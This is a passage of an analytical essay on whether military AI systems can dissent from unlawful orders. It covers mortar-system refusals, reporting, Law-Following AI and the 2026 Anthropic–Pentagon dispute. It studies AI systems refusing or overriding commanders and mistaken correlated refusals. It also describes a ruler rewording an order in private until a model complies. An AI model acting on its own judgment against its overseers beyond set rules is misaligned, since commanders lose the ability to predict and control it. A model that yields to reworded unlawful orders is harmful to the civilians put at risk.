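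Warnings alone would probably not have stopped Lieutenant Calley, who told Thompson to mind his own business. Reporting looks more promising. Thompson complained to his superiors when he returned to base, which seems to have helped bring about the order to stop the killing. A drone could send the same report within seconds, with pictures, and without a frightened private having to decide whether to go over his lieutenant's head. Because the army later covered up the massacre, the report should also go to someone outside the brigade.

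The false-alarm calculation is a strong argument against using drones as enforcers. A drone with the error rates above would threaten its own side's soldiers about fifty times for every crime it interrupted. Soldiers would shoot it down, and an enemy could dress his fighters to trigger it. A mistaken warning or report does far less harm, because a person can look at the pictures before anyone gets hurt.

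### At the farmhouse

Back at the mortars, the system has sent the captain its picture of the yard and asked whether he knows who is there.

He may reply that the family left at five and that these are the gun crew. That answers the question, so the system should log the reply, check it against the picture and fire if they are consistent. If the camera plainly shows children, the system should ask the battalion. It has little defence against a plausible lie, although the log will preserve what he said.

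If the officer who gave the order to fire does not answer the system's question, the system should ask again after a few seconds, then hold fire and send the picture to the battalion. If he answers that he knows the targets are children and wants them dead, the system should refuse, and neither he nor the battalion commander should be able to override the refusal. The system should also report the exchange at once, because he can still give the order to a human crew.

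The hardest case is when the captain replies that a machine gun in the house is firing on his platoon and that he accepts the family may die. The system can show him how far the blast will reach, offer smoke to hide the platoon, or, if there is time, send the order to the battalion commander for confirmation. But another warning would give the captain no new facts, and the remaining question is whether the deaths would be excessive.

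## Forms of dissent that depend on an accountable person

When the captain replies that he accepts the family's deaths because a machine gun in the farmhouse is firing on his platoon, the mortar system has no more facts to give him. A sergeant in its place could still dissent in ways that seem to require a person. She could make him confirm the order and so take responsibility for it, object to the battalion at the risk of her career, or refuse because she could not live with having fired. No court can try a machine, and it has no career and, as far as anyone can tell, no conscience. But some of these forms of dissent serve purposes that a machine can achieve in another way.

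### Responsibility after an override

When a German official remonstrates and a superior confirms the instruction, responsibility passes from the official to the superior. A machine has no responsibility to pass on. If a captain overrides a system's objection to a mortar attack and the attack kills a family, he answers for it much as he would if he had fired a mortar himself. Slavkovik and colleagues propose making him accept liability on a screen first, but this changes little in criminal law, where his guilt depends on what he did and what he knew.

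The system's warning changes what the officer knew, and unlike a sergeant's recorded doubt, it can count only against the people who ignored it. If the system also sends its objection to the battalion and the battalion commander confirms the order, there is a record of what both officers knew.

The more often the system is wrong, the less the record proves. If only about ten of a brigade's 509 objections are right, as in the earlier example, a captain can reasonably say he had learned to discount them. A log of which picture he opened and what reason he gave for going ahead is much better evidence than a log showing only that he dismissed a warning. But he cannot defend the attack by pointing to the system's calculations. Annett and Giordano accept that a command system should be able to trace its output to its sources, but add that "data citation is not moral reasoning", because knowing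 which data weighed most does not explain why the attack should have happened.

The system's silence may cause more trouble than its warnings, because a captain who shells a house full of civilians could plead that the machine raised no objection. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, argues that people who use such systems keep their duty to disobey unlawful orders. Australian law, his example, excuses a soldier who obeyed an unlawful order only if he did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that it was unlawful. Soldiers should therefore check a system's output, for example against observers on the ground or a satellite picture, and should not assume it is right because it has been reliable before. They don't need to understand the system in depth, just as passengers trust an autopilot without understanding it, but training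 in how it reaches its conclusions would help them know when to doubt it. The duty also applies outside combat, where a wrong recommendation might leave civilians to drown in a flood.

This works well for the captain, who can send the drone round the house again, but badly for a gunner who gets a target from a system and has 20 seconds to approve it. If the gunner had no way to check the target, the Australian rule may excuse him, and prosecutors would have to turn to the officers who put the system into service. Those officers chose a weapon whose targets nobody could question in time, but it would be hard to show that any of them knew about this house.

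### Objections without fear or ambition

A machine risks nothing by objecting, but an army could reproduce part of the effect of risk by limiting how often the machine may object. If the mortar system could interrupt the captain only five times a day, it would have to choose its strongest doubts, and he would know that it had ranked each one above others. A small penalty for objecting has a similar effect on a sergeant. But the sixth doubt of the day might concern the family in the yard, so an army could safely ration only minor questions.

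The opposing view is that machines would be better dissenters because they have nothing to lose. When people keep their objections to themselves, the reasons are often personal. The second-in-command of the *Greeneville* thought the periscope search was too short but kept quiet in front of the guests, and none of the instructors at Coesfeld asked which regulation allowed the exercise. A machine would ask a general the same question it would ask a lieutenant, and would ask it again the next day.

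Grimal and Pollard take this view further than most lawyers. They compare a robot's refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which nobody regards as insubordinate when it lowers the nose after the pilot has raised it too far. Because the law of war requires commanders to take all feasible precautions before an attack, they conclude that commanders will one day have to use such systems to question their own decisions, and will have to respect a system's refusal.

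Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that the comparison is weak, since a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after the system acted on false readings from a single sensor and the pilots could not overcome it. A weapon that can refuse orders could fail in the same way. Grimal and Pollard also assume that future systems will decide well enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious". Critics they cite reply that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and nuanced reasoning. The argument about fear doesn't depend on these assumptions, since even a smoke alarm has no fear. But fear is only one cause of silence, and a machine that cannot tell a child from a crouching soldier will still not object.

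Machines are also subject to some of the pressures that make officers agreeable. Developers adjust models according to what users approve of, and an army that finds objections tiresome will probably ask for a version that makes fewer. A machine has no ambition, but the people who want to sell it do, and after a few rounds of purchasing it may object as rarely as officers who are protecting their careers.

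### Rules in place of a conscience or a licence

A machine's instructions can supply the kind of written standard that the navy nurse at Guantanamo relied on. An army could tell a medical robot never to force-feed a prisoner who understands what he is refusing, and the robot's superiors could read the rule in advance. In one respect this would protect the prisoner better than the nurse's refusal did, because a colleague could take over from the nurse, but every copy of the robot would refuse and the commander would have to find a person willing to force-feed him.

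But an army can usually rewrite the instructions of a machine it owns, whereas the navy could not rewrite the nurse's professional code. The ban therefore holds only as long as something prevents commanders from changing it. For doctors, an outside licensing body helps prevent such changes.

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed something similar under the name Law-Following AI. As Hernandez Delgado summarises it, an AI agent would have to refuse illegal actions even when they served the person it worked for. O'Keefe and colleagues call systems without this limit "AI henchmen". The law would impose duties on the agent without making it a legal person with rights. For high-risk uses, above all by governments, nobody could deploy an agent until it was certified as meeting a defined standard of obedience to the law.

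Hernandez Delgado finds this legally workable because some bodies already have duties without being legal persons. Spanish investment funds, for example, have their own assets, can be sued and need a regulator's permission to operate. Similarly, regulators could fine a fund set aside for an AI system or withdraw the system's permission to run. A fine would compensate the family in the farmhouse, but it would hurt neither the machine nor the captain. Withdrawing permission is the more useful sanction because the army would lose a weapon, which would give senior officers a reason to care about the captain's orders.

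The harder problem is deciding what it means to follow the law. A system that follows the letter of the law may find a course of action that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. To follow the spirit, it needs the moral judgement that a legal standard was meant to make unnecessary. This problem arises immediately in the law of war, which forbids "excessive" civilian deaths without giving a number.

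Conscience in the strict sense does not carry over to machines. Major Pfaff won his case because of his moral distress, whether or not he was right about the war. Nobody has shown that a machine suffers in this way, so an army has no comparable reason to respect a mistaken refusal and can judge a machine's refusals by their results.

### Inferring intent and recognising a lawful wrong

A machine may be good at inferring what a captain would have ordered if he had known the machine-gun crew had moved to the orchard, especially if it can draw on hundreds of his earlier orders. But under mission command, sergeants answer to their captain for how they use their freedom, whereas a machine does not, so the captain bears the whole risk of its misreading him. Annett and Giordano consider behaviour that nobody programmed or anticipated a serious problem in a command system, because operations depend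 on predictability.

An army could let the system depart from its orders only by using less force. The system could hold fire on the empty house or put smoke into the field without asking, but it would need a new order to shell the orchard. This limits the damage from a wrong guess. However, if the enemy has jammed the radio, the platoon gets smoke when it needed the machine gun silenced, and jammed radios were General Milley's main reason for wanting initiative.

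If the order is lawful but wrong, the law expects the sergeant to fire too, so the family loses no legal protection when an obedient machine takes the sergeant's place. The family does lose the chance that a person will refuse anyway and accept the consequences. theiceman's Substack article *Trump Says Urging Troops to Refuse Illegal Orders Is "Sedition"* describes Richard Rynearson, an American air force major who flew armed Reaper drones from New Mexico. After a briefing in 2011, he refused to take part in a strike he believed was unconstitutional. A machine could do the same only if someone had authorised it to follow its own reading of the Constitution over that of the government's lawyers. Few people would want a weapon to have that authority, because it could be just as confident when its reading was wrong.

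Machines can also make a lawful wrong harder for people to notice. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, warn that an appearance of precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement. If the system labels three expected deaths "proportionate", the captain may feel that someone has already weighed them. It would be better for the system to give him the number and let him judge whether it is proportionate.

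### A hundred crews and a hundred copies

Some platoons near Kafr Qasim had the same instructions as the men who carried out the massacre but let people through. If copies of one program had guarded every village, they would probably all have let people through or all have fired.

Suppose a ruler orders 100 crews to fire on a crowd, and the operation collapses if at least 20 refuse. In one army, the crews decide independently. In another, the crews are 100 copies of one model, which all decide alike because they receive the same order and the same information.

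| Chance that any one crew or machine refuses | Operation collapses: 100 independent crews | Operation collapses: 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 20% | 54% | 20% |
| 30% | 99% | 30% |

On average the same number refuse in both armies, but the copies either all refuse or all obey. The copies are a weaker check when a fair number of soldiers would refuse, and a stronger one when hardly any would. Real crews fall between these two cases, because their members share training and loyalties, and one refusal makes the next easier.

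The bigger difference is that a ruler can test an order on one copy of a machine first. If he asks colonels whether they would fire on a crowd, one of them may warn a senator. With a machine, he can give the order in private and reword it until the machine agrees, and then all 100 copies will probably agree too. A model that refuses 98% of unlawful orders may therefore be a poor check on someone who has a week to search for the 2% it would obey.

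Copies of the same system would also make mistaken refusals together. If 100 independent crews each have a 5% chance of wrongly holding fire, the army loses the use of about five mortars. If 100 copies of one system face the same situation, there is a 5% chance that it loses the use of all of them, and an enemy who finds a trick that stops one copy can use it to stop the rest.

Nohle argues that soldiers need a right to refuse partly so that they can correct flaws in the process that produced an order. Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert she cites, called force without reflection "mechanical slaughter". His doubt that robots could recognise illegal orders is less convincing now, since current models refuse most plainly worded criminal requests. But replacing soldiers with machines would still remove the separate decisions that individual soldiers make, even if every machine recognised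 crimes better than the average soldier.

Using models from several developers would restore some independence, though probably less than it seems, because developers train them on much of the same text. Keeping people in the chain of command would restore more. If each officer could command at most 50 machines, a ruler who wanted to use 10,000 would need the cooperation of 200 officers, any of whom might object or tell others about the order.

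### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, compared autonomous drones with soldiers during a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. He told the *New York Times* that constitutional protections in the armed forces depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that a swarm of autonomous drones worried him for that reason (quoted in Salon, 2026). In a later interview, he imagined ten million drones under one person or a few, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

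American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told the company in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called its concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, and threatened otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to invoke a law compelling it to provide its services without the limits.

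Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He said that current systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and could not exercise the "critical judgment" of professional troops, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later reached the press, Amodei dismissed that agreement's safeguards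 as "safety theater".

The Pentagon maintained that the two limits were unnecessary. DW reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn’t the Hero We Need* reports a Pentagon official's argument that the department's own regulations already required human judgement in attacks. Amodei said that the Pentagon's compromise wording contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", which conceded nothing. The dispute was less about what the Pentagon would do than about who could change the rule, because a department can rewrite its own regulation but needs the other side's consent to change a contract.

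Two courts then took different views. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the usage limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and once a model was deployed, the company could not see how the Pentagon used it, alter it or shut it down. She also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond those limits. The Pentagon's best evidence that it had was a statement by its technology chief, Emil Michael. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That arrangement would have let a private company decide on overrides, and a commander could reasonably object to it.

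On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The statute did not require hostile intent. The evidence was that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Lin had found that the refusals came from a commercial version of the model, and that the company had worked promptly to resolve them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority also relied on Anthropic's influence over the model through training.

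The ruling matters for any machine that can refuse an order, because it treats a model's possible refusal at a bad moment as a security risk, whatever the reason. Seventeen former national security officials warned that developers will stop setting safeguards if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The majority's worry is still real, because a commander who cannot predict when his weapons will stop cannot plan an attack. The obvious remedy is to publish and test the conditions for refusal beforehand.

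In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes.

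### Who sets a machine's threshold

A soldier decides for herself, within the law, how serious a concern must be before she objects, but someone else has to make that decision for a machine. The commander, the supplier and the legislature each have a claim to make it.

The captain knows the mission, so he or his superiors should be able to adjust how often the mortar system asks questions. He should not control when it refuses, because an officer planning a crime would first set it to refuse less often. For the same reason, a president should not control this either if refusal is supposed to check him.

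The supplier knows best where its model fails, so it has good reason to refuse to sell a system for a task the system cannot do. That knowledge is a weaker reason for the supplier to decide which lawful operations are acceptable, since nobody elected it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that disagreed with Lin, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not reserve control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on. Competition also weakens the supplier's limits, because the Pentagon can buy from whichever company asks for the fewest. Amodei said that it was not "tenable in the long term" for a private company and the Pentagon to argue this out, and that Congress should act, though it was slow.

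A legislature has the best claim to set the minimum requirements, because it already decides which orders bind soldiers and its rules also bind the president. A statute could list the acts that a system must refuse no matter who confirms the order, require published error rates from independent tests, and let the armed forces decide how often systems ask ordinary questions. The statute would have gaps, and a legislature loyal to the president might never pass it. But it could also set how many machines one officer may command, which a supplier can hardly control after delivering the model.
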